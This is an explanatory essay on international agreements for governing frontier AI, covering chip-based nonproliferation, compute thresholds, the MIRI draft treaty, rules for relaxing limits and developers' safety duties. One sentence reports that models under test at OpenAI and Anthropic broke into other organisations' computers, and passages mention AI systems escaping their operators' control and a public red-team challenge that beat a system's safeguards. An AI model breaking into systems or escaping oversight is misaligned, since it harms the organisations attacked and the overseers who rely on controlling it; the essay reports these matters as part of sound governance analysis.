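# Minimum safety conditions for developing general-purpose AI under international agreement: shared standards, nonproliferation and benefit sharing

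## What is being proposed, and where does the idea come from?

Several proposals for governing artificial intelligence would have the leading states agree on a short list of conditions for building the most capable systems. Most combine three promises: members hold their own developers to common safety standards, stop dangerous systems and the means of building them from spreading, and share the benefits with states that accept the rules. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe 2024) gives a compact version, with an outline taken from the bargain over nuclear energy that governments put together between 1953 and 1968. Cullen O'Keefe directs research at the Institute for Law & AI and used to work at OpenAI.

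The proposal concerns general-purpose AI. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks rather than a single job. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, so which systems count as frontier changes over time.

A developer makes such a system by training it. A program runs very large amounts of text, images or other data through a network of simple connected units and adjusts the strength of the connections when the network makes an error. These strengths, called weights, are numbers in a file, and whoever holds the file can run the model and alter it. Some developers let anyone download the file, which makes the model open-weight. Bengio and colleagues warn that nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is released, and that users can remove its safeguards more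 easily.

Training compute is the total number of calculations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to a law firm's blog post, Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. AI chips are processors designed for this arithmetic, and frontier developers buy or rent them by the tens of thousands. A chip doing a thousand trillion operations a second would need about 3,200 years to perform 10^26 operations, while twenty thousand such chips at full speed would need about two months.

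### Why chips

An AI developer needs data, algorithms, chips and skilled people. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) compares these as places where a government might intervene and judges chips much the best. Data and algorithms are information, so once someone has published them, others can copy them for almost nothing and states can do little to stop it. The American government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. Talent is hard to measure, and civil liberties rightly limit what a government may do to control it.

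Chips are physical objects that inspectors can count, and because each has a measurable speed, a state can estimate what a given stock could train. Whoever holds a chip can deny others access to it, and only one developer can use it at a time. Large clusters are also conspicuous because they use so much power. Sastry and colleagues calculate that 20,000 top-end chips, at 10.2 kilowatts for every eight, would draw more than 25 megawatts before cooling and networking, and the largest sites now draw many times that. Very few firms can make advanced chips. When the paper appeared, the Dutch company ASML was the only maker of the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactured the large majority of those chips, and Nvidia held over 90 percent of the market for designing data-centre graphics processors. A handful of governments could therefore decide who gets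 the chips.

Model weights, however, are also information. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips, but running one copy of it may take only a few dozen, so chip controls give states more power over who can build such a model than over what happens once someone steals or publishes its weights. Efficiency also improves, so a capability that needs a giant cluster this year will need a smaller one later. Sastry and colleagues accept that chip controls may affect when a capability spreads, and who gets it first, more than whether it spreads at all. On that view, the controls give governments time, and much of their value depends on how governments use it.

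### Why one state's rules are not enough

Suppose one country requires developers to test whether each model can help someone engineer pathogens, and forbids the release of any that gives real help. If a company in a neighbouring country without this rule releases an equally capable model, people everywhere, including in the first country, are exposed to whoever misuses it. The same is true of loss of control, which Bengio and colleagues define as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. A system that escaped its operators in one country could spread to others.

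Strict rules also put a country at a disadvantage. O'Keefe expects governments to loosen their laws to attract capital and talent, and some to want state-controlled systems of their own. In a podcast interview that same month, Frazier, O'Keefe and Patja's *Cullen O'Keefe on "Chips for Peace"* (2024), he argued that developers would exploit whichever jurisdiction has the weakest rules ("regulatory arbitrage"), undermining high standards set by any one state.

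O'Keefe argues that if lax regulation would lead to a global catastrophe, every state has an interest in common minimum standards. But governments may disagree about the risk. A government that takes the danger seriously will want strict rules as long as it can trust the others to keep them. A government that thinks catastrophe is improbable will see mostly the burdens of regulation and be tempted to stay lax whatever the others do. An agreement has to persuade both kinds of government, so the proposals combine shared standards with benefits for states that join and disadvantages for those that stay out.

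### The nuclear bargain

In his *Atoms for Peace Speech* to the United Nations General Assembly, Eisenhower (1953) said that the United States no longer had a monopoly on atomic weapons. The Soviet Union had exploded its own, and he expected the knowledge to reach other countries in time, "possibly all others". He proposed that the governments principally involved give some of their uranium and fissionable material, which both reactors and bombs require, to a new international agency. The agency would guard the material and allot it to medicine, agriculture and, above all, electricity for regions short of power. These contributions would begin to shrink the military stockpiles. He saw it as a great virtue that the plan could start small, before countries agreed on a system of worldwide inspection, and he insisted that the Soviet Union take part.

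The statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (1956) entered into force on 29 July 1957. It gave the agency power to supply materials and training for peaceful uses, to set safety standards, and to run safeguards, which are accounting and inspections meant to detect the diversion of material to military use. These powers correspond in some form to the three parts of the later AI package, which are benefit sharing, shared standards and nonproliferation. But the agency could apply its safety standards and safeguards only to projects it assisted or where states asked for them, so it relied on assistance to gain access.

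The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, signed on 1 July 1968, is a trade between states with nuclear weapons and states without them. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Those states promise not to transfer the weapons or help others make them (Article I). All other parties promise not to acquire them (Article II) and to accept IAEA safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear activities (Article III). In return, all parties keep the right to civilian nuclear energy and undertake to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment and know-how (Article IV), although civilian help can also bring a state closer to building a weapon. All parties, including the nuclear-weapon states, must pursue negotiations on disarmament in good faith (Article VI). Two further clauses matter for AI. Suppliers may not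 export fissionable material, or the special equipment for producing it, to a state without nuclear weapons unless safeguards cover the material, so access to the scarce input depends on accepting inspection. Any party may also withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk.

Sastry and colleagues give the nuclear regime some of the credit for a low rate of proliferation and the absence of nuclear terrorism, but note that North Korea built up its arsenal partly through illegal supply networks. They also note that the rules developed over decades in response to crises. The treaty now has 191 parties, and they are quarrelling. The United Nations meeting report *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) records the third five-yearly review conference in a row to finish without an agreed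 text. A dispute over Iran ended the last efforts at compromise. Afterwards the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told the nuclear-armed states that it was simply wrong to assume others would keep their commitments while disarmament made no progress. Her complaint matters to anyone who wants to copy this bargain, because it concerns what the powerful states were supposed to do in return.

### Chips for Peace

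O'Keefe keeps the nuclear exchange of restraint for benefits but replaces enriched uranium with AI chips. Instead of disarming, the leading states would offer to regulate their own industries.

Under the first commitment, safety regulation, every member would ensure that frontier systems developed or deployed on its territory meet consistent standards, drawn narrowly to prevent global catastrophes. Developers would test each model for specific dangerous capabilities before deployment. If it had none, only national law would apply from then on. If it had any, clear rules would determine whether and how the developer could deploy it. O'Keefe expects ordinary technical safeguards and law enforcement to be enough in many cases. Governments would find the relevant developers by monitoring the companies that use the most cloud computing, leaving nearly everyone else alone.

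Under benefit sharing, the states that stand to gain most from frontier AI would have to fund programmes for other members, especially those in the Global South. These could include subsidised access to models, help adapting them to local needs, data-centre capacity to run them, training for local staff, and cash. O'Keefe does not claim to know the right mix. He wants the recipients "in the driver's seat" when members decide it, partly because many recipients think the IAEA's programmes delivered less than promised, and partly because China makes competing offers with fewer conditions.

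Nonproliferation is the commitment to keep states outside the agreement from developing or obtaining high-risk systems, except on terms the members set together. The tools include security rules against the theft of model weights and export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, with controls perhaps extending later to cloud computing and dangerous weights. More speculatively, mechanisms on the chips could block certain uses. O'Keefe thinks the whole arrangement might at first look much like COCOM, the committee through which Western states coordinated export controls during the Cold War.

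Each commitment depends on the others. Regulation is expensive and slows development, and shared benefits compensate for that. Both would fail if an outsider could build the same systems without rules, which export controls are meant to prevent. Export controls alone, however, would amount to a cartel of rich countries. When Frazier and colleagues put the charge of "neocolonialism" to O'Keefe, he took it seriously. He said this was why he had placed benefit sharing ahead of nonproliferation, and that without generous sharing the scheme risked being unjust. He countered that the present course is also unjust, because rich countries are set to keep most of the gains while the whole world carries the risk. That reply works only if the sharing is real. The essay's greatest weakness is that benefit sharing, which makes the rest fair, is also the part it describes in least detail. O'Keefe also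 warns that badly designed sharing could let a state take the chips and weights and then leave the agreement.

An intergovernmental body would issue standards, as the IAEA does on nuclear safety and the Financial Action Task Force does on money laundering, and each state would write them into its own law. There would be no world regulator. Experts from the body would carry out inspections, members would review one another, and the strongest states would use their intelligence services and diplomacy, as they already do. A state that broke the rules would risk expulsion, which would cut it off from frontier chips and models.

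The core members would be the United States and its democratic allies in Asia and Europe, because they hold the supply chain. O'Keefe's list of these allies includes Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands, Germany and Britain, and he says that they and the United States account for over 90 percent of the chain's value. Most other states could join if they accepted the whole package. Eisenhower wanted his main rival included from the beginning, whereas O'Keefe leaves open whether China would join. He concedes that if China builds its own chip industry, the agreement would be seriously weakened unless China joined. *Seizing Global AI Regulation*, a Harvard law student's commentary in JOLT Digest, goes further and proposes inviting countries that could become technologically independent, even if they are not like-minded, because leaving them out might produce a rival bloc.

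O'Keefe acknowledges other limits. Chips have far more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium, so restricting them hurts more innocent people. Nuclear inspection took decades to develop, and nobody knows yet whether states can verify and enforce an AI agreement at a cost they would accept. Arms control bodies are chronically underfunded. The scheme also works best when private companies build frontier AI and governments regulate them in good faith. Governments may regulate a national champion too leniently, or build systems themselves for security reasons, and states are bad at policing their own military programmes.

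Sastry and colleagues add a difference that seems more damaging to the nuclear analogy than any of these. A stolen bomb design is of little use without fissile material, but stolen or published model weights let a person with moderate skill skip the expensive training step, a problem with no equivalent in nuclear control.

### What has changed since 2024

Two of O'Keefe's premises about AI are out of date. In 2024 he judged frontier models "not very useful" for making biological weapons, citing an exercise at the research organisation RAND in which language models gave would-be attackers answers that were inconsistent, wrong or easy to find online. In 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards because, as Bengio and colleagues report, their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make such weapons. This doesn't prove that the models do help,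 but the risk can no longer be assumed to lie only with later generations of models. O'Keefe also described general-purpose AI agents, systems that pursue a goal through many steps with little supervision, as a possible direction for the technology. By the end of 2025 agents could reliably finish some programming tasks that would take a person half an hour, and the systems of December 2026 far exceed that.

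The American lead has shrunk but not disappeared. All four of the leading developers on O'Keefe's list were American, and the strongest public models still come from American companies. But open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by less than a year in November 2025, according to the second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), and the best open-weight models are now Chinese. Members of a chip club could keep outsiders from the newest capabilities for a while, but not from those a year old. O'Keefe had already told Frazier and colleagues that Chinese firms had surprised observers by making fairly advanced chips on older machines, and that he would not call the hardware lead extremely stable.

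US policy has also changed. O'Keefe counted the Biden administration's executive order on AI and its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights among the signs that the United States was ready to lead, but the government has since withdrawn both, according to JOLT Digest. Together, these changes strengthen the case for common safety rules but make the rules harder to impose on outsiders, which is a reason to consider designs that rely less on American dominance.

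### The range of proposals

The main proposals differ in how much authority states would hand over. Harmonised national rules, as in Chips for Peace, are at the mild end, with each government applying common standards through its own law. Under certification, an international body would judge whether each country's regulation meets the standard, and members would refuse to trade in AI products or chips with countries that fail. A single joint laboratory, often modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, would pool members' chips and researchers, and in the strictest versions nobody else could develop frontier AI. A halt would stop all training above a set limit until states agreed that it was safe to resume.

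O'Keefe chose the mild end because he thinks states are too protective of their sovereignty to let an international regulator govern their AI industries directly. He was judging the politics of 2024, and those who favour a joint laboratory or a halt would answer that national regulators racing one another cannot be trusted with the job. The argument so far is almost entirely about institutions that do not exist. *Global Governance of AI*, from the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit, counts dozens of proposed institutions and finds that governments had created none of them, with the possible exception of a UN scientific panel and a UN dialogue on AI governance.

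## Which AI projects would the rules cover, and when could the limits be raised?

Whatever institutions states choose, they need a threshold that separates the few AI projects the rules cover from all others. Most proposals base it on training compute. An agreement that holds back development also needs a way to decide when the threshold can be raised, and very few people have written about that.

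### Counting the operations

A language model is trained on text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter (a weight in the network) to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to correct the model. Training compute is therefore roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens.

A rule that limits training compute has to specify which parameters count. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters, but only 37 billion are active for any one token. Its developer reports that it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Multiplying the active parameters by the number of tokens and then by six gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) give a figure of 3 × 10^24 in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.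 Using all 671 billion parameters instead would give 6 × 10^25, which is eighteen times too high.

Inspectors who know neither number can instead estimate the total operations from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by their top speed, the share of that speed they achieve and the running time. Scher and colleagues do this for sixteen H100s, Nvidia chips commonly used as a reference, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. At half their top speed, they would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24.

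*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the recent proposals and explains why so many start from training compute. Models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable, and more capable models can do more harm. Developers can also estimate the compute before training begins. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, whom the review cites, call a compute threshold an "initial filter" because it excludes nearly all developers with little effort, letting regulators concentrate on the few remaining projects. But the observed relationship between compute and capability could weaken, and capability predicts danger even less reliably than compute predicts capability.

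### Where the proposals put the line

The proposed compute thresholds differ by up to a factor of ten thousand. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would start regulating at 10^21 FLOP, and in a separate paper they would reserve everything above 10^24 for a multinational laboratory. Tolga Bilge's draft treaty reserves everything above 10^23 for a joint laboratory, which may not exceed 2.5 × 10^25. Robert Trager and others, who devised a certification scheme for national regulators, suggest 10^24. The campaign group PauseAI suggests 10^25, together with limits on parameters and expected capability. *Article 51* of the European Union's AI Act, which is already law, also uses 10^25.

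The table's figures for the first four proposals come from Scholefield and colleagues. The last column shows how each proposal would treat a new training run the size of DeepSeek-V3's.

| Proposal or law | Rules begin above (FLOP) | Joint laboratory only above | Prohibited above | A run of 3 × 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil (two papers) | 10^21 | 10^24 | – | Joint laboratory only |
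| Bilge | 10^23 | 10^23 | 2.5 × 10^25 | Joint laboratory only |
| Trager and others | 10^24 | – | – | Regulated |
| PauseAI | 10^25 | – | – | Below the compute line |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | – | – | Below the compute line |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 | – | 10^24 | Prohibited |

Those sixteen H100s would reach the lowest figure in the table in less than a day, but would need twenty years to reach the EU's. The thresholds also have different legal effects. In EU law, a model above the threshold is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which gives its developer extra duties but doesn't require it to stop. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, exceeding 10^24 breaks the agreement. National thresholds have tended to be higher than those in the international proposals. President Biden's executive order, since withdrawn, required reports above 10^26, and a Californian bill that the governor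 vetoed would have applied its safety duties above the same figure.

The second tier is based on the idea that a training run too risky for a competing company may be acceptable in a laboratory that several states control. Duncan Cass-Beggs and others propose tiers without numerical thresholds. They would send projects above a "tolerable" level of risk to a joint laboratory and prohibit those above an "unacceptable" level until adequate safety methods exist. Leaving out numbers avoids tying the rules to a poor measure of risk, but a developer could not tell in advance which tier its project fell into, and two governments could easily disagree about it.

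### The MIRI draft

The strictest detailed text comes from Scher and colleagues on the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit. It aims to stop anyone from building superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, until somebody knows how to do it safely. They think learning how could take decades.

Training runs below 10^22 FLOP would need no approval. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer would have to hand over its code, give supervised access to its data and use only techniques on an approved list. On-site inspectors from both the United States and China would then have to approve the run in writing. A technical body could pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities. Runs above 10^24 would be illegal unless the same body permitted them for purposes it considered safe, such as medicine or self-driving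 cars.

The draft has a separate rule for models that already exist. In mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and the weights of many were public. Governments cannot stop people from using those models, but they might stop anyone from improving them much, so the draft prohibits further training of an existing model with more than 10^23 FLOP.

Either inspector may refuse, so China could block a mid-sized training run in Texas, the United States could block one in Shenzhen, and either could block one in Paris. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, another version of the text on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, keeps the same compute levels but spreads power more widely. It has a council of five permanent and ten elected members, and it counts thirty days without a response from the agency as approval. Two members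 can change the rules faster than fifteen, but it is hard to see why France or India would give two rival powers a veto over their laboratories.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous, and they would rather set the limits too low than too high. Models trained with 10^22 FLOP have so far looked harmless. The prohibited level is slightly below the compute used to train near-frontier models in August 2025, which leaves some room for better methods. They note that treaties have set limits below existing levels before. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, for example, the naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships.

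Developers could still find better methods under a compute limit, so the draft restricts research too. The restrictions cover research into making general-purpose training much more powerful or efficient, spreading training over unmonitored sites, and improving AI chips. Nobody could fund, teach or publish research that the technical body classed as prohibited. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, could continue.

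Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea" but argue that it can't be avoided here. If efficiency kept improving, ordinary computers would eventually be enough to train a dangerous system, and they don't think states should monitor those computers. Progress can also be sudden. The transformer, the network design behind modern language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold, which matches roughly two years of ordinary progress. A quite different approach to AI might need few chips.

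To support the research limits, Scher and colleagues cite the American doctrine that some nuclear information is secret from the moment anyone produces it. The courts never settled whether that doctrine is constitutional, because the government dropped its 1979 case against a magazine. The failed attempt to contain the RSA algorithm is a less encouraging precedent. But the limits might be easier to enforce on AI research, since Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the restricted work. The research limits are the hardest part of the draft to defend to a scientist, but without them the compute limit would soon have little effect.

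### How fast a fixed limit loses its meaning

Researchers measure training efficiency by how much less compute a newer model needs to reach the same score as an older one. Scher and colleagues assumed that the compute needed falls threefold each year. Bengio and colleagues report a range of two to six. Anson Ho's best guess, in Epoch AI's February 2026 newsletter *The least understood driver of AI progress*, is tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between two and fifty.

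Suppose states limit training runs to 10^24 operations when the largest models take 10^26. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a legal run would match those models in a little over four years. At tenfold a year it would take two years, and at fiftyfold about fourteen months.

MIRI's later estimate is worse for its draft. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published a month after the draft, found improvements of 16 to 60 times a year between 2023 and 2025. That figure measures the fall in the compute developers need to match a level someone else has already reached, which is what matters for a fixed limit. The post forecast about a twentyfold improvement for the following year, with a range from two to two hundred.

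These measurements are poor. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also finds a median of about tenfold, but its estimates range from twofold to 400-fold, and its authors consider the method "quite unreliable". Developers often do not publish their training compute, and some tune their models to the tests.

A cap may also slow the erosion. All these estimates come from years in which training runs were growing, lately about fivefold a year according to Bengio and colleagues. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that most of the measured gain came from the move to the transformer and a better balance between model size and data, and that gains were far smaller at small scales. At 10^16 FLOP, a decade of better algorithms may have brought only a twentyfold improvement, less than better hardware did. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*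 concludes that the apparent progress would have been much smaller without growing compute.

It would be unwise to build a treaty on this, because the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP and their results were extrapolated to runs a hundred thousand times larger. Epoch AI also notes that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. It thinks better data is the more likely explanation, and a compute cap would not stop people from collecting better data.

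The European threshold shows how a fixed number can become outdated. Thomas Regnier, a spokesperson for the European Commission, told Out-Law that many models had probably passed 10^25, while DeepSeek had reached frontier capabilities while staying below it. MIRI's *Summary* of its draft puts the number of models above 10^25 at about 30 in 2025. In *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, Bertuzzi (2025) reported that France and Germany wanted the threshold raised to spare their own companies. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the international safety report, also supported a revision. The Commission can change the number by itself, but in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that it still had not committed to doing so, with tens more models about to cross the threshold.

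Miotti and Wasil want treaty members to review the threshold at least once a year, and Heim and Koessler would revise it as often as every couple of months. Judging by the European record, either pace looks optimistic for a conference of rival states. Scher and colleagues offer a better approach. They would let the head of the technical body change a threshold immediately when delay would be dangerous, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

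### Distillation and computation after training

A developer can also get around a compute limit through distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the larger model's capabilities using 3 percent of the compute. DistilBERT was an early, small language model, so the ratio may not hold at the frontier. But the MIRI draft counts only the computation that adjusts the small model's own weights, and many open-weight models are available to learn from. The technical body could keep distillation off the approved list for monitored runs, although no such list applies to runs below 10^22 FLOP.

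A limit on training compute can also miss improvements made after the main training run. Developers use post-training to teach a model to reason at length, then give it more computation for each question it answers. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model. A regulator who ranked the two by training compute would have judged GPT-5 the lower risk, even though it is more capable. *AI software progress* also describes reasoning models as an improvement as large as the transformer, at least on some benchmarks.

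Scholefield and colleagues note that researchers disagree on whether a threshold should count computation used after a model's initial training. The MIRI draft counts post-training but sets no limit on how long a finished model may spend on a problem. It favors stopping development before any model is dangerous merely to run, because policing everyday use would be far more intrusive. As of August 2025, its assessment was that existing systems were not obviously capable of speeding up the creation of superintelligence.

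That judgement now looks dated. Epoch AI found that contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, completed very demanding pieces of code on about 2 percent of their working days in the second quarter of 2025 and about 8 percent a year later. Epoch AI reads this as a sign that AI is helping, though the data cover only one project at one company. Still, if AI systems can do the research that the draft prohibits, inspectors would have to watch what chips are running as well as what they are training.

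### Limits on capability instead

An alternative is to restrict what a system can do, which Scher and colleagues would prefer. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) suggests that states could prohibit systems that copy themselves without help, carry out cyberattacks above a certain level, or perform a large part of today's mental work. Such limits would still be meaningful when training became cheaper.

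Nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so a test may find a dangerous ability only once the trained model exists as a file that someone could steal. The tests are also immature. Scholefield and colleagues report that changing the wording of a prompt can change the result considerably, and the British government's AI institute has said that evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. Luca Righetti, whom they cite, points out that a model that fails a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes may still be unable to help a novice build a weapon. A treaty limit would therefore have to rest on a result that governments could keep disputing.

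Finke adds that nobody has yet defined capability levels precisely enough to stop a determined developer from getting round them. States would also disagree about which abilities are too valuable to give up. One of his examples would restrict a system that could do much of the world's office work, which is the product the companies are trying to build.

The sensible compromise is to use compute to choose which developers to examine, then use their models' capabilities to decide what happens next. The EU already allows something close to this, since *Article 51* lets the Commission designate a model for its capabilities even if it falls below the compute line of 10^25 FLOP. Scholefield and colleagues propose auditing developers above a compute line and letting national safety institutes pause them. Small, efficient models would still escape examination unless the line came down over time,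 but France and Germany have been pressing the EU to raise its line.

### When to raise the limits

Governments that accept a limit will want to know how it ends. Finke reviewed eight earlier agreements for guidance: the START nuclear arms treaty, the Washington Naval Treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, the Paris climate agreement and the ozone agreements. None contains criteria for deciding that its purpose has been met and it can lapse. Their exit provisions mostly cover how a state can withdraw while the problem remains.

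Finke imagines that the NATO countries and China cap training compute but can't switch off one another's chips, so they keep their word mainly to protect their reputations. They would raise the cap in steps, each triggered by what he calls a relaxation condition. He judges possible conditions by four criteria. A condition should be accurate, meaning that it tracks whether the danger has really fallen, even when companies try to satisfy it on paper. It should be verifiable, leaving no doubt about whether states have met it. It should preserve sovereignty by giving a government some way out if its view of the risk changes. It also helps if earlier treaties have used something similar.

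He puts accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. This order depends on his assumption that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s and expect great economic gains from it. A government that expects such gains has good reason to want an accurate condition, because each unnecessary year of restriction would mean losing some of them. A government less worried about AI would probably care more about its freedom to leave.

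A fixed term for the limits is easy to verify and has plenty of precedent. But the end date isn't tied to the danger, and companies that expect the limits to expire can spend the interval preparing to race. Expert judgement can track the danger, but it is harder to verify and has less precedent. States could ask a council of scientists whether lifting the limits would noticeably raise the chance of catastrophe over, say, 25 years. Governments might then reject the answer because they worry about different things or are more or less cautious than the council.

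They could instead ask the council to decide narrower questions, such as whether developers can prove mathematically that a system will not produce harmful output, or explain all of its behaviour from its internal workings. But a narrow test can mislead, as Finke describes. Paid testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make one system produce harmful content, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developer opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. If a treaty had made the first result its condition for relaxing the limits, it would have relaxed them for a system that could still be made to produce harmful content.

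Finke also finds other possible conditions for relaxing the limits inadequate. A period without AI accidents would provide little evidence about systems larger than the limit allows, and someone who wanted the limits to stay could cause an accident on purpose. If relaxation depended on creating a joint global project, any state whose membership was essential could keep the limits in force by staying out.

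Finke's recommendation borrows from the ozone agreements, in which states first promised to study the problem and only later agreed to cut emissions. AI is developing too fast for that, so he would have the limits apply from the start and leave the conditions for relaxing them to be decided later. A new organisation would have five years to propose these conditions, which would cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and social upheaval. If members could not agree on its proposal, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

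This puts the decision off until people know more, which is reasonable, but a deadlock would favor a state that wants the limits gone. Since an extension needs agreement, that state can refuse and wait for the limits to expire. The MIRI draft instead favors states that want to keep the limits, because it has no end date and either the United States or China could block any increase. Scher and colleagues suggest waiting for a years-long record of solving problems in making AI do what its developers intend, along with controls on misuse and a monitored global project. A state that doubts those conditions will ever be met might never sign.

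Gains in efficiency are a further difficulty for Finke's plan. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, a compute limit left unchanged for five years would allow models that would have needed 100,000 times that much compute when the limit was set. Finke accepts that a cap slows development without stopping it. But on the faster estimates, the limit would in effect loosen long before the organisation had finished its work, and members would need a procedure for lowering it.

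### Leaving early

Finke would let a member withdraw after four months' notice if extraordinary events required it. He has in mind a country outside the agreement, previously far behind, that obtains enough chips for a training run at the permitted limit and begins to build a data centre. He chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long, and members need to be free to respond before the new one opens. The notice period is short for a treaty, near the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in a study he cites.

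The calculation works only if the limit is high. Finke assumes that a training run at the limit would occupy an entire frontier data centre. At MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP, a thousand H100s would finish the largest legal run in about twelve days, and a country could house them in an existing building.

If no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause, citing the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty. That treaty is an odd example, because any party could end it with two years' notice and no explanation, and Japan gave notice in 1934. Even without the clause, the general law of treaties sometimes lets a state withdraw after a fundamental, unforeseen change of circumstances, and Finke thinks an outsider overtaking the members might qualify.

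Scher and colleagues ask for twelve months' notice so that the remaining members have time to make sure the departing state cannot compete. Finke's notice period is instead meant to let members leave in time to compete. During the year, the departing state would have to give up or disable its larger clusters of AI chips and its chipmaking equipment. After that, other members could still sabotage or attack its facilities if they had credible evidence that it was working towards superintelligence. A government ready to break with the agreement might well refuse to hand over its chips, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme after the country left the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

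## What would a developer have to do before building or releasing a system?

A compute threshold determines which projects a regulator examines. No single proposal lists everything the developers of those projects would have to do, but together the proposals cover a project from start to finish. A developer would register the training run, assess its risks, test the model for named dangerous abilities, secure the model's weights, contain the model during tests and internal use, report incidents, admit outside auditors, and accept a decision on whether to continue the project or release the model. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models under test had broken into other organisations' computers, which provided evidence about several of these duties.

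### Before training starts

Registration is the easiest duty to check. Robert Trager and others propose requiring firms to get a licence before training above a compute threshold, with cloud companies refusing service to anyone without one. Scholefield and colleagues would also require cloud companies to identify their customers and report how much compute each one uses. A developer would file the size, location and purpose of each training run, and the regulator could compare the filing with the cloud company's figures. A developer that owns its chips has no cloud company to report on it, so the regulator would have to check chip sales records or visit the developer.

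The risk assessment is harder, because any company can list hazards. Several proposals would therefore have developers present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk stays below a set limit. *Safety Cases* (Clymer and others, 2024) notes that six British industries already present safety evidence this way.

If the limit concerns cyberattacks, for example, the developer would list the ways its model could help an attacker, work out how each could lead to serious damage, and present tests in which the model fails at the necessary steps. If the model passes those tests, the developer needs a different argument, perhaps that its safeguards keep users from accessing the ability. The British government's AI institute helped publish a template for arguing that a model lacks the ability. Marie Buhl and others, whom Scholefield and colleagues cite,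 expect early safety cases to rest on tests like these and later ones to use mathematical models or proofs.

A safety case also needs a numerical risk limit to meet. The American nuclear regulator's goal is that damage to a reactor's core should happen less than once in 10,000 years of operation. Engineers can estimate that from the failure rates of pumps and valves, but nobody has comparable figures for an AI model. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) proposes that a project's board set the limits, with less tolerance for an irreversible loss of control than for some other risks. It also acknowledges that a watertight case for a very advanced model may be impossible before anyone has trained it. It therefore proposes a new safety case at each of a series of thresholds, so approval before training would cover only the work up to the next one. Each case would include emergency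 plans in case a danger appears after the project has started using the model internally.

### Who has to prove what

In *Taking control* (2023), Miotti and Wasil propose prohibiting development above a compute threshold unless the developer provides "affirmative evidence of safety". They argue that society already expects this of people who do dangerous things. They cite nuclear reactors in the United States, whose builders must show before construction that a reactor would raise cancer rates among people nearby by less than 0.1 percent. Ideally, they would also require AI developers to explain how their systems reach conclusions, but they accept that nobody can do this yet and would settle for a broader assessment showing that risks stay below a set level.

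In *Affirmative safety* (2024), Wasil and others want developers to provide technical evidence about the model's outputs, internal workings and training, and operational evidence about how the company operates. They acknowledge that the technical research is at an early stage.

Luca Righetti instead assumes that governments will have to show that a model is dangerous before they can stop it, and asks what result would persuade a sceptic. His example is a randomised trial of whether people without expertise could make a biological weapon with a model's help. He recommends starting with a convincing experiment like this and working backwards to a test that is practical to run.

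The two positions differ most when the evidence is inconclusive, as it usually is at present. Miotti and Wasil's rule would then delay the project, while Righetti's assumption would let it go ahead. The choice of who bears the burden of proof would therefore decide many cases before any testing.

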